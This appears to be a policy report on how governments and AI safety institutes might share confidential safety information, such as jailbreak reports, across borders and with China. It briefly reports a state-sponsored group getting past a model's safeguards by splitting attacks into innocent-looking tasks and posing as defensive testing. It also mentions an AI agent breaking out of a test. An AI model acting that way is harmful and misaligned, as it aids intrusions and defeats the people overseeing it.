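The House seems to have dropped the provision. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The most likely place for section 411 was the bill on international standards, U.S. Congress' *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026), but as introduced that bill has no coalition, membership criteria or bar on China. It would set up a website listing standards projects and pay up to half the cost of holding standards meetings in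 the United States. The House Science Committee later replaced the text, but it described the changes as conforming and technical, and none of the further amendments it lists would restore the coalition. The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety rules, does not mention foreign governments.

A nearly identical clause remains in a Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Two senators from each party introduced it in February, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bills incorporated into the House draft. The Senate text is slightly stricter on China. If the trade finding were made, the House draft would require officials to determine whether a coalition with China served US security, while the Senate bill would require "a detailed justification" for why exchanging information with China's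 government does so. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but did not become law.

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte suggested in September that the House could combine its bills for a vote in December. After that, any new version would need support from the Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

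H.R. 9363, another of the House bills, matters more for confidential information. It would establish CAISI in law and let its director "share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar institutes abroad. The House Science Committee text excludes only institutes located in a "foreign adversary", a term it defines using a defence procurement law's list of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress wrote that list to stop the Pentagon buying certain magnets and metals from them. If Congress changed the list to protect a supply chain, it would also change which safety institutes could receive information about AI.

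This clause might give CAISI statutory authority to share, which it now lacks, though a court could find "share information" too vague to cover trade secrets. The clause sets no conditions on the partner's secrecy law, security or use of the material. An institute in an eligible country would qualify even if it posted everything it received online, and only the director's judgment would keep the files from it. The committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It also adopted several amendments, listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the final wording may differ.

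Officials can apply a list in seconds, and a listed government cannot persuade a junior official to make an exception. Supporters of the Senate bill valued this clarity. In statements published by Sen. Todd Young's office (2026), the head of one advocacy group praised the bill for "drawing a clear line against influence by foreign adversaries". But a list mainly records which governments its drafters distrusted at the time, and removing a name can look like a concession. A list also does nothing to stop an unlisted country from passing material to a listed one.

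### Legal or political character

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC investigate consumer fraud and deception on behalf of foreign agencies, even if the conduct doesn't break American law. In deciding whether to help, the FTC must consider whether the agency will reciprocate, whether helping would harm the US public interest and whether the practice is likely to injure a significant number of people. Because the FTC weighs these factors together, a small agency that can offer little in return can still get help in a serious case.

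The act also absolutely bars the FTC from giving investigative help to an agency from a state that the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism. The bar lasts until the government rescinds the finding. The FTC checks the State Department's list and does not have to assess the country itself.

Relying on the terrorism list makes the FTC's decision easy but ties it to foreign policy that has nothing to do with fraud. The United States removed Cuba from the list in 2015 and restored it in January 2021. President Biden moved to remove it again in January 2025, and President Trump reversed this within a week. Sudan left the list in 2020 after agreeing to compensate victims of past attacks, around the time it agreed to normalize relations with Israel. A consumer agency in either country could have gained or lost eligibility without changing how it worked.

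The terrorism bar can also fail to exclude countries that a sender of AI secrets would want to keep out, since a government can spy on foreign companies without sponsoring terrorism. China, for example, is not on the list of state sponsors. The SAFE WEB Act partly addresses this by requiring a foreign agency to show a legal basis for keeping confidential files secret before it receives them. An AI law that copied only the terrorism bar would omit this confidentiality requirement, which is more useful.

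The CLOUD Act of 2018 has a much fuller test of a country's character. US law generally stops American technology companies from giving the content of people's messages directly to foreign police, but the act lets the US government lift this restriction by making an agreement with a foreign government. The act is not a direct precedent for sharing safety reports, because the material it covers belongs to companies' customers and not to the US government, but its procedure for judging a partner could be adapted.

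The Attorney General must certify, with the Secretary of State's agreement, that the partner's law gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties, both as written and in practice. The factors include:

- adequate laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence, which joining the main international convention on cybercrime can demonstrate
- respect for the rule of law and for non-discrimination
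- respect for human rights, including fair trials, free expression and freedom from torture
- clear legal limits on the agencies that may demand data, with accountability for how they use it
- a commitment to the free flow of information and an open internet

The partner must also give the United States reciprocal access to data. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement. Courts cannot review the certification, but the Attorney General must review it every five years, and the agreement ends if the certification is not renewed.

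In the act's first seven years, only the UK and Australia obtained agreements. Several of the factors require political judgment by officials of the same government that negotiated the agreement. After years of talks, they have little reason to conclude that an ally's courts are too weak. Unlike a bare list of countries, the published factors and the five-year review at least require them to give reasons.

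Of these factors, accountability for agencies that demand data is more relevant to AI safety information than free assembly, because it directly affects whether a security service could take a partner's files. A sender that does not want to help a repressive government might still care about free assembly, but it should state that reason openly. Otherwise a country excluded for repression might improve its secrecy law in the hope of qualifying and still be refused.

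### Capability and conduct

In 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain, which had helped it build the atomic bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nevertheless barred exchanges of information on atomic energy, even for industrial use, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement. While they were considering the bill, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the arrest of the British physicist Alan Nunn May made them more anxious about leaks.

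Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Congress relaxed the ban a little in 1951 and 1954, and in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, it let the US share weapon design information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The president also had to determine that the exchange would not pose an unreasonable risk to US defence. The congressional committee responsible explained that testing a few weapons would not be enough, because the ally had to be able to make a variety of them on its own. Britain qualified, having tested hydrogen bombs, but France had not yet tested any nuclear weapon.

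This test has a sensible rationale, since telling a country what it already largely knows does little to spread dangerous knowledge, and a capable partner has something to send back. But the test rewarded countries for acquiring the weapons whose spread Congress feared. France tested its first bomb in 1960. According to Richard Ullman's 1989 article *The Covert French Connection*, American officials avoided the restrictions from the early 1970s by listening to French scientists describe their plans and indicating when they were on the wrong track.

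The 1958 test also did little to measure whether a country could keep secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and his arrest in 1950 helped end talks on renewing cooperation. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had handled atomic matters in Washington, defected the following year. Britain qualified in 1958 despite both cases. Excluding it for its spies would have been hard to justify, since Soviet intelligence had American sources at Los Alamos too.

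In AI, the effect of a capability test depends on which capability it measures. If joining required a country to have its own leading developer, the UK would fail, and governments would have another reason to race to build powerful models. Requiring a competent testing institute would instead give governments a reason to fund one. Section 411's "high level of scientific and technological advancement" could refer to either capability. Kenya's institute might well not qualify, despite its work on the joint tests. The draft still leaves US officials free to work separately with emerging economies.

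Tests of conduct exclude a country for something it has done. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme after Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system would collect information about the aircraft and that Russia would obtain that information. Turkey had not leaked anything, but it had created a way for secrets to leak. Congress later set conditions for Turkey's return, including that it no longer possess the Russian system.

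Turkey's exclusion is a better model than a vague standard of good behaviour, because the conduct was specific and connected to the secret, and Turkey knew how to reverse it. The Great American AI Act draft has a much looser test. Its section on public datasets for training and evaluating AI forbids data sharing with any government whose conduct the Secretary of Commerce determines to be "detrimental to the national security or foreign policy of the United States". A dispute over tariffs or a vote at the United Nations could arguably qualify. The clause may also achieve little, because the section is about data that the government makes public.

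A sender may also exclude a partner after a leak, as tax offices did when they stopped sending data to Bulgaria. Automatic exclusion would give partners a strong reason to hide leaks. Under a fairer rule, a small leak that the partner reported promptly would lead to tighter security, and senders would reserve exclusion for concealment, deliberate misuse or a refusal to fix the fault.

### China's own laws

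In February 2025, China's government set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety bodies. It is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research institutes, some of which develop AI models. Suppose the UK institute considered sending the association a report containing a working jailbreak.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is the most obvious problem. It requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request necessary help from them. As its defenders point out, the law also requires these agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and democracies have compulsory powers too. But a Chinese researcher who wanted to refuse a request would have no independent court to turn to, and the British sender would be unlikely to learn of it.

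China's rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, are more specific. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

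A jailbreak may not count as a flaw in a network product, so these rules might not apply to the UK's report. When they do apply, they direct information to the Chinese state and away from foreign testers. If a Chinese institute found that an AI model could exploit a flaw in foreign hospital software, it could tell the software's maker, but perhaps not the UK institute.

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law also requires organizations in China to get official approval before giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. The EU AI Office may well count as such a body because it can fine developers, so a Chinese developer could need approval before answering its questions. The UK institute has no enforcement powers, so the article is less likely to cover it, though China's other rules on sending important data abroad could still apply. Article 36 also lets Chinese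 authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so a government that shares nothing with China will probably get little in return.

The newest restriction is a proposal that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Foreign institutes could therefore continue to test most Chinese models without help from China, but a Chinese institute might need a licence to send them unpublished technical methods. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the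 listed technologies must already register in advance.

China would fail a test that requires a partner to protect shared information from its own security agencies, and it would have trouble sending much in return. The tests in American law are less consistent. Section 411 excludes China by name, H.R. 9363 excludes it as a "foreign adversary", and China would almost certainly fail the CLOUD Act's criteria. But the SAFE WEB Act's terrorism bar would not exclude it, and it would pass any test of technical ability because Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download.

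### Whether to cooperate with China

The main argument for excluding a partner is that the most useful safety information is also useful for attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organizations. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to do defensive testing. A government that sent Beijing a collection of working jailbreaks could make similar attacks easier.

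Safety research can also improve a rival's models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers used it to make models better behaved, but it also made them more capable. They add that a hostile partner could hide a back door in software the two sides build together.

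A country that shares information with China could lose its other partners. If the UK sent Chinese officials an American developer's test results, it would probably lose access to that developer's models and to American information. The political risk has grown recently. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter export controls after US officials suspected that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

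Supporters of limited cooperation argue that even if China is excluded, people in most countries can still download its models, and a serious accident with one could spread across borders. Chinese developers and officials therefore need to know how to test models well and what to do when something goes wrong. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, gives a different reason. According to Saxena, he regards international engagement as part of AI safety because he hears competition with China used as the argument against safety rules. He plans a bill that would let American AI laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety metrics, testing protocols and verification methods.

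The Cold War offers some support. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control. Each side learned how to check the other's compliance while keeping its own warhead designs secret.

The same study compares four areas of AI safety research by the risks of working with a rival. Verification mechanisms and protocols seem particularly well suited to cooperation. Verification mechanisms let a country check that another is keeping an agreement, for instance on how it trains models, and protocols are agreed procedures for safety work. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers are much riskier to cooperate on, because they involve sensitive national security information. Measuring the benefits of cooperation was outside the study's scope,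 so it does not show whether cooperating in the less risky areas would be worthwhile.

Critics can reply that even safety devices reveal secrets. According to a 2007 New York Times report, China asked the United States in the 1990s for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused, partly because it feared the technology would reveal too much about American weapons. The refusal may have protected American designs, but it also denied China help in preventing an unauthorized launch.

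A simple calculation shows why both camps can be right about different documents. Let B be the benefit to the sender if the partner has a document, H the harm if the partner misuses it, and p the chance of misuse. If the sender gets the benefit whether or not the partner misuses the document, sending is worthwhile when B is greater than p × H, which is the same as p being less than B/H. If misuse of a working jailbreak would do 50 times as much harm as sharing it does good, the sender must be more than 98% sure that the partner won't misuse it. Sending an incident-reporting procedure makes sense even if the partner is certain to misuse it, provided the misuse would do only half as much harm as sharing does good. These figures are invented, but any rule that treats every document alike will give the wrong answer for some documents.

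On this reasoning, governments should keep jailbreaks, developers' secrets and weapons-related tests from Chinese bodies, at least while Chinese law gives intelligence agencies such broad powers. They can still hold technical talks with these bodies on procedures and verification, because those talks would mostly use material they could publish anyway, and little of it needs a legal gateway for confidential information. Section 411 would have made this harder by barring China from a coalition on standards, where the risk is relatively low.

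### Allies that change and governments that own developers

The tests also give conflicting results for countries other than China. The table gives rough judgments on four possible partners for the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not a member of the AI network but is an important American partner in AI.

| Partner | List of four adversaries in H.R. 9363 | Criteria like the CLOUD Act's | High technical ability |
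|---|---|---|---|
| China | Excluded | Would almost certainly fail | Would pass |
| Kenya | Eligible | Uncertain | Would probably fail |
| UAE | Eligible | Would probably fail | Would probably pass |
| UK | Eligible | Has passed, with a renewal in 2024 | Passes on testing, but fails if it needs a leading developer |

An ally can change its policy soon after passing a test. The US Attorney General renewed the UK's CLOUD Act certification in November 2024. Within a few months, the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups. Members of Congress asked the administration to reconsider the agreement, but the next scheduled review was almost five years away, so US officials dealt with the dispute through diplomacy. In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Because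 a five-year review is too slow for this kind of change, a sender needs the right to suspend sharing at once, and the partner should have to report any new law or order that affects the material.

But a sender can also use suspension to punish a policy it dislikes. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it shared, and reportedly did not restore full access until 2009. New Zealand's anti-nuclear policy had not made it any worse at keeping secrets. Section 411 carries a similar risk for the EU. If American officials decided that a government with strict AI rules was not "like-minded", they could exclude a partner whose confidentiality law is among the strongest. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in talks with Washington on AI in the summer of 2026, a European representative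 insisted that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

The sender's own policy can also change. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the US export order of 12 June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. Bullock argues that the government was caught by surprise and used powers designed for other purposes. Britain or Japan could have passed every test in the table and still lost access that day. Passing the tests does not protect a partner from a change in the sender's policy, so a partner that relies on American information would need a promise of notice or a stated procedure for suspension.

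The UAE's government, for example, owns a developer, so it could use a rival's secrets without leaking them. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. If the UAE set up a safety institute and asked for American test results, H.R. 9363 would not prevent the US from sharing them. A UAE official told Axios that "trusted partners" should be included in decisions on controlling AI, so that they apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. That is a reasonable request, but an official who helps set the standards may work for a government that owns a developer subject to them.

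None of the exclusion tests above deals directly with ownership. The closest is the 1994 antitrust act's check on foreign states' proprietary interests. Excluding every government with a stake in an AI company would go too far, because it would rule out countries such as the UK and France, whose state investment bank has invested in the developer Mistral.

The risk of a leak depends on the size of the partner's stake in a developer and on who can see the file. A small holding run by an investment bank gives a safety institute little reason to leak, but a shared minister or shared staff could give a rival developer direct access to the material. A sender could ask each partner to declare such interests and name the people who would read the file. It could then withhold details that would help the partner's developer, such as a rival's training methods, and still share the finding that a model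 is dangerous.

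## Terms that govern material after it is sent

A partner that fails some of the tests may still be able to receive material if it accepts strict terms. Suppose UK AISI has a report on a jailbreak that makes a popular model find flaws in hospital software, and South Korea's institute asks for a copy. The institute's host, ETRI, develops AI itself, its researchers may fall outside the criminal law on leaks, and the National Assembly can demand its documents. The terms of the transfer can address the first two problems fairly well, but not the third.

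### What a promise can make up for

Terms work best when they cover things the recipient controls. For example, ETRI can promise that only certain engineers will read the report, that none of them works on ETRI's own models, and that it will dismiss anyone who leaks the report.

Terms agreed between sender and recipient do not bind the receiving country's courts, legislature or intelligence agencies, which have not agreed to them. The standard contract terms for sending personal data abroad have the same limit, so the CJEU (2020) held that a sender must add other safeguards where local law gives the authorities too much access, and stop sending if it cannot find adequate ones. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), which covers securities regulators, is likewise by its own terms not intended to override domestic law.

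The EU's data protection board, EDPB (2021), advises that contracts and internal rules alone will generally not stop foreign authorities from accessing personal data, and that sometimes only technical measures will. For example, a company can encrypt the data and keep the key in Europe. Encryption is less useful for a jailbreak report, because the Korean engineers have to read it. UK AISI could instead remove the working prompts or keep them on its own system. The board also warns against relying only on the fact that a recipient has had no past requests from authorities, so it would not be enough for ETRI to say that the National Assembly had never asked for such a report.

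### Who may see the material, and for what

Originator control lets the sender of a document control who else sees it, and it can be very strict. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* quotes a 1970s definition that requires the originator's "continuing knowledge and supervision" of how others use the material.

Originators do not have to approve each transfer individually. American agencies once needed the originator's approval before passing on any classified document from another agency. According to CustomsMobile's *Sharing other-agency classified information*, a copy of a US regulation, they may now pass newer documents to other American bodies unless the originator has marked them as needing approval. Guidance from the ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also lets originators approve a list of recipients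 in advance. Such a list would suit AI institutes. For example, UK AISI could approve ETRI's safety institute and the Korean agency that protects hospital networks as recipients of the report, and require them to ask before showing it to anyone else.

The control should also cover anything the recipient writes from the report, since a summary can contain the same secret. The UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* offers suitable wording, as it defines sensitive information to include material derived "in whole or part" from intelligence. But a court can overrule the originator, as the Court of Appeal unanimously did in *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010).

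A purpose limit restricts what permitted readers may do with the material. Under IOSCO's memorandum, a regulator may use information for the purpose in its request or within the same general framework, and needs consent for anything else. That framework includes public enforcement proceedings, so even a permitted use can make the information public. Terms for sharing a jailbreak report should be narrower. They could allow the Korean institute to check and repair hospital software, but forbid it to use the report to train models or carry out attacks. Such a limit is difficult to enforce because misuse is hard to detect. If ETRI's next model resisted the jailbreak, UK AISI could not tell whether ETRI had used the report or found the weakness itself.

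Naming the individual readers makes the other terms easier to enforce. The FDA's rule on sharing with foreign governments, which FindLaw reproduces, covers contractors as well as employees and requires commitments on behalf of both the organization and the individual. Visiting scientists can see even trade secrets if they sign a confidentiality commitment, declare that they have no disqualifying financial interest, and read the material on the FDA's premises while the agency keeps physical control of it. A Korean engineer could similarly read the working prompts in London, though this takes time and serves only a few people.

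### Demands for disclosure

If a court or legislature demands the material, the sender needs to know before the recipient hands it over. IOSCO's memorandum requires the recipient to notify the sender before complying with a legally enforceable demand, and to assert any available exemptions. These terms are stronger than the notice clause in the Australia–Canada memorandum.

Even a careful agreement may have to allow some disclosures. Under the 1994 antitrust act, an agreement cannot stop American officials from giving foreign evidence to a defendant in a case they have brought, if federal law entitles the defendant to see it. Prosecutors could face the same duty to disclose if they charged someone with using a jailbreak and relied on a foreign institute's report.

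The recipient's law sometimes forbids it to reveal that an agency has demanded the material. The standard data terms partly address this. As the CJEU described in 2020, the recipient may keep the demand secret but must still tell the sender that it can no longer comply with the terms. The sender then knows to stop sending material, but not why. An AI arrangement could copy this, but the message would probably come too late to protect the report the agency had demanded, and a strict enough secrecy order might forbid the message too.

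### Deletion, audits and breach reports

Under the standard data terms, a recipient that can no longer comply because of its own country's laws must return or destroy the data and every copy. An AI institute should also delete material when it has finished using it, because it can't leak a file it no longer holds. But public bodies may have to keep records. US agencies, for example, generally cannot destroy federal records without the National Archives' approval. The sender should ask about such duties and about backups before sharing anything.

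An audit lets the sender check whether the recipient has kept its promises. The data terms let a European supervisory authority audit the foreign recipient. For a single report, the right to see the access log would be cheaper than a visit. The log would show who had opened the file and when, but not what they told their colleagues.

Breach reporting needs a broad definition of a breach. An FDA (2023) staff guide counts any disclosure that violates the confidentiality commitment as a breach, so an email to the wrong ministry would qualify even if it did no harm. This seems right, because a recipient that doesn't have to report minor leaks will be tempted to classify serious ones as minor.

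The antitrust act requires a partner to report a breach "promptly", but terms for AI should set a limit in hours. A late report does more damage in AI because a developer that learns of a leaked jailbreak can often block it before many people have used it, while a company can do little about leaked business plans.

### Suspension and termination

A securities regulator can leave IOSCO's memorandum with 30 days' notice, and its confidentiality obligations continue afterwards. The Australia–Canada memorandum does not provide for confidentiality to continue after a party leaves. Thirty days is a sensible notice period for ending a partnership, but it is too long to keep sending jailbreaks to an institute that has lost control of its network. An AI arrangement should let the sender suspend transfers immediately, with a longer process for termination.

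The sender could have a right to suspend sharing or, as under the data terms, a duty to do so. A duty is useful in diplomacy because UK AISI could tell its Korean partner that it had no choice. But it can also cause needless harm by stopping exchanges that the fault doesn't affect. If the fault affects only the protection of trade secrets, the duty should apply only to reports that contain them, and the institutes should go on exchanging test methods.

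### Whether the developer must agree

Medicines regulators can sometimes share a company's confidential information without its consent. The FDA may give a foreign regulator confidential commercial information if the company agrees in writing, or if the agency determines that sharing information about a product's safety, efficacy or quality would serve public health. FDA regulations require express written consent before the agency sends manufacturing trade secrets abroad, although Congress added a limited exception in 2012. The recipient must also promise not to release the information without permission from whoever created or submitted it, unless the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential.

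Companies have less say in other fields. The antitrust act does not entitle them to a warning before a transfer, and IOSCO's memorandum gives non-signatories no right to suppress information or challenge a request.

The FDA's distinction would work well for AI. Requiring a developer's consent seems appropriate for sharing its weights, its training methods and the design of its safeguards. Telling the developer should be enough for sharing a finding that its model is dangerous, because a veto would let it block the findings that other governments most need. Telling it before the transfer also gives it a chance to correct mistakes and start fixing the problem.

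A developer with no legal duty to cooperate can refuse access next time. UK AISI can reduce this risk by putting the distinction in its contracts before testing begins. It could also offer the developer a remedy. Under the standard data terms, people whose data the recipient mishandles have a right to compensation. A non-binding memorandum can't give a developer that right, but a separate contract between the developer and the receiving institute could.

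### Thurnherr's scheme

The most detailed proposal for sorting AI safety information is Thurnherr's from 2025. It advises the UK and US institutes on what to share with the international network, and asks three questions about each piece of information:

1. Could sharing it increase trust, build capacity, foster consensus or bring some other benefit?
2. Does it include potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
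3. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If sharing would bring a benefit, the answers to the second and third questions determine the class.

| Class | Answers to questions 2 and 3 | Items |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | No to both | Lessons on running an institute, and its strategy; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation infrastructure, such as Inspect; definitions of AI incidents |
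| "Gray Area": decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of pre-release tests, shared after release; results of post-release tests |
| "High Trust": keep from the network for now, perhaps share with a trusted ally | Yes to at least one | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of pre-release tests, shared before release; access to unreleased models; proprietary information, such as weights, datasets and algorithmic secrets |

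The scheme is simple enough for an official to use, and it accounts for timing. The same test result moves from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" on the day the developer releases the model.

Its main weakness is that it never weighs benefit against risk. Once an item passes the first question, a huge benefit counts no more than a small one, so a "yes" to the third question would keep even an urgent warning about hospital software from being shared with the network. Some placements are also debatable. Detailed evaluation methods, for example, are in the "Gray Area", although their usefulness to attackers seems to warrant a "yes" to the third question. The paper says that future work should split these broad categories into finer ones.

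Thurnherr did the research in 2024 and expected it to become outdated. According to the paper, it would need revision if the UK and US institutes lost their information advantage, if the network's structure or membership changed, or if the two institutes gained powers to compel developers. Some of these changes have happened. The network now concentrates on measurement, and CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began. The UK and US institutes' powers have not changed.

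The UK and the US are also no longer in the same position as senders. A reported White House request in September 2026 left UK AISI waiting for models that American agencies already had. According to CEPA, the US has run a classified benchmarking process since June. Its results will fall under secrecy rules that the scheme doesn't cover. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release, so its contracts may settle a question before an official consults the scheme.

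The list of items includes break-ins at AI companies, but it also leaves out cases where an agent breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Under the questions, a full report on such an escape would probably fall in "High Trust", even though every institute that runs similar tests could benefit from the warning.

### Stricter terms for riskier material

Thurnherr's classes say whether to share but not on what terms. A sender could attach terms to each class, so that a partner qualifies for some material and not for the rest. One possible version is:

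| Class | Terms | What the partner needs |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | None, or credit to the source | Nothing further |
| "Gray Area" | Stated purpose, no onward disclosure without consent, breach reports within 24 hours, deletion after a year | Staff under a duty of secrecy, and a public-records exemption that probably applies |
| "High Trust" | All of these, plus named readers, access logs, immediate suspension and the developer's consent for trade secrets | Penalties for leaks, limits on security agencies' access, and security at least as good as the sender's |

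South Korea's institute would qualify for the first class. It might qualify for the second if ETRI put its researchers under contract and its lawyers expected the trade-secrets exemption to apply. It would probably not qualify for the third, so its engineers would have to read the working prompts in London.

The classes work better for parts of a document than for whole documents. UK AISI could send the Korean institute the finding about hospital software and most of the test results, and hold back two pages of prompts. If a single class covered the whole document, the other thirty pages would be restricted as tightly as those two.

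To keep officials from using the strictest class too often, the sender could require them to give a written reason each time and to set a date or event that ends the restriction. For a jailbreak, that event would usually be the developer's fix.

### The risk of a leak

Suppose a sender gives one report to ten partners, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak in the first year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If all ten keep the report for five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so the sender has good reason to insist on deletion.

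Now suppose that a leak would do 100 units of harm and that the report is worth 1 unit to each partner. The partners gain 10 units in total, but the expected loss in the first year is about 0.18 × 100 = 18 units, so the sender should withhold the report. A short warning might be worth only 0.6 units to each partner, but a leak of it might do only 5 units of harm. The partners would then gain 6 units, against an expected first-year loss of about 0.9. The warning is worth sending even if it is certain to leak, because the gain of 6 units is larger than the loss of 5.

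The number of partners matters less than how reliable they are. The tenth partner adds about 1.7 percentage points to the risk of a leak in the first year. But if one of the ten has a 10% chance of leaking the report, the total risk rises to 25%, and leaving that partner out lowers it to 17%.

Real leaks may not be independent, because institutes use the same software and face the same hackers. Suppose that in one year out of twenty a flaw in shared software raises every partner's chance of a leak to 21%, and that in other years it is 1%. The average is still 2%. Because leaks now tend to happen in the same year, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 18% to about 14%, while the chance of two or more rises from 1.6% to 3.7%.

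Correlation between partners' leaks therefore makes it slightly safer to share a single report with all of them, since a second leak of the same document does little extra harm. But it makes sharing different secrets with each partner riskier, because many of those secrets can leak in the same year. It also makes several years without a leak weaker evidence of good security. If one partner leaks, the sender should check whether the others have the same fault, and perhaps suspend transfers to all of them until it knows.

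All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This suggests the benefits of sharing are large, but a ranking can't show whether they exceed the harm from a particular leak.

### Emergency warnings

A country that meets none of the usual conditions for receiving confidential information can still have hospitals that use the vulnerable software. The sender can give it a short warning that names the software, the protective step to take, the deadline and a person to contact. The warning would leave out the prompts and the method, and usually the name of the model. The recipient's secrecy law hardly matters, because the sender should assume that the warning will leak.

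Other fields already separate warnings from confidential cooperation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites two of the main examples. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments agreed after Chernobyl, requires a country to notify other countries if a release of radiation may affect them. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread across borders, and it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Neither agreement makes warnings conditional on the recipient's secrecy law.

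AI institutes could adopt a similar test, using the first three criteria. They would also need a quick procedure. Under IOSCO's memorandum, regulators can make urgent requests by phone and confirm them later in a signed document, and are asked to volunteer useful information. An AI institute would need a duty officer authorized to send a warning at night. Developers would also need to agree to this in advance, because a contract that requires consent each time could delay the warning for days.

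The sender should still check whether the warning will reach someone who can act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on this readiness. Its criteria include whether the national computer emergency team belongs to an international network, whether the country has an AI-specific agreement on sharing risk information, and whether it has joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. If a country scores low, the sender would have good reason to phone the health ministry as well, but not to withhold the warning.

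Short warnings have drawbacks. A hospital may not switch off a system because of three sentences with no evidence, especially if the last warning was a false alarm. If the warning names the software, attackers also learn where to look. The sender can state how confident it is and, when the danger allows, wait to send the warning until the software's maker has a fix.

### Warnings to China

According to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, can imagine sharing safety warnings even with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. An engineered disease could spread from any country to the rest, so a warning would also protect the sender's own people. Chinese officials would probably understand such a warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the EU's code of practice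 shares many emergency goals with Chinese frameworks, and that the EU and the US are also moving towards rapid incident reporting.

A warning can reveal a capability. If Britain tells China that an unreleased American model can design a dangerous virus, China learns that such a model is possible, who built it and whose network to attack. Bucknall and colleagues list this exposure of sensitive information about strategic technology among the risks of cooperating on safety. Leaving out technical detail doesn't fully remove the risk, because the most valuable detail may be that something works.

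The objection is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. Chinese laboratories can test it themselves, so a warning reveals little beyond what the sender's testers noticed. If a Chinese company made the model, the Chinese government is also best placed to make the company withdraw it, though that would not remove the copies people already had.

A warning about an unreleased American model would be the least useful kind, since people in China can't use the model, and it would also reveal the most. The sender could wait, or recommend a precaution that makes sense anyway, such as stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The hardest case would be a theft of the model's weights, because other countries would urgently need to know what the model could do, but the thieves would learn this from the warning too.
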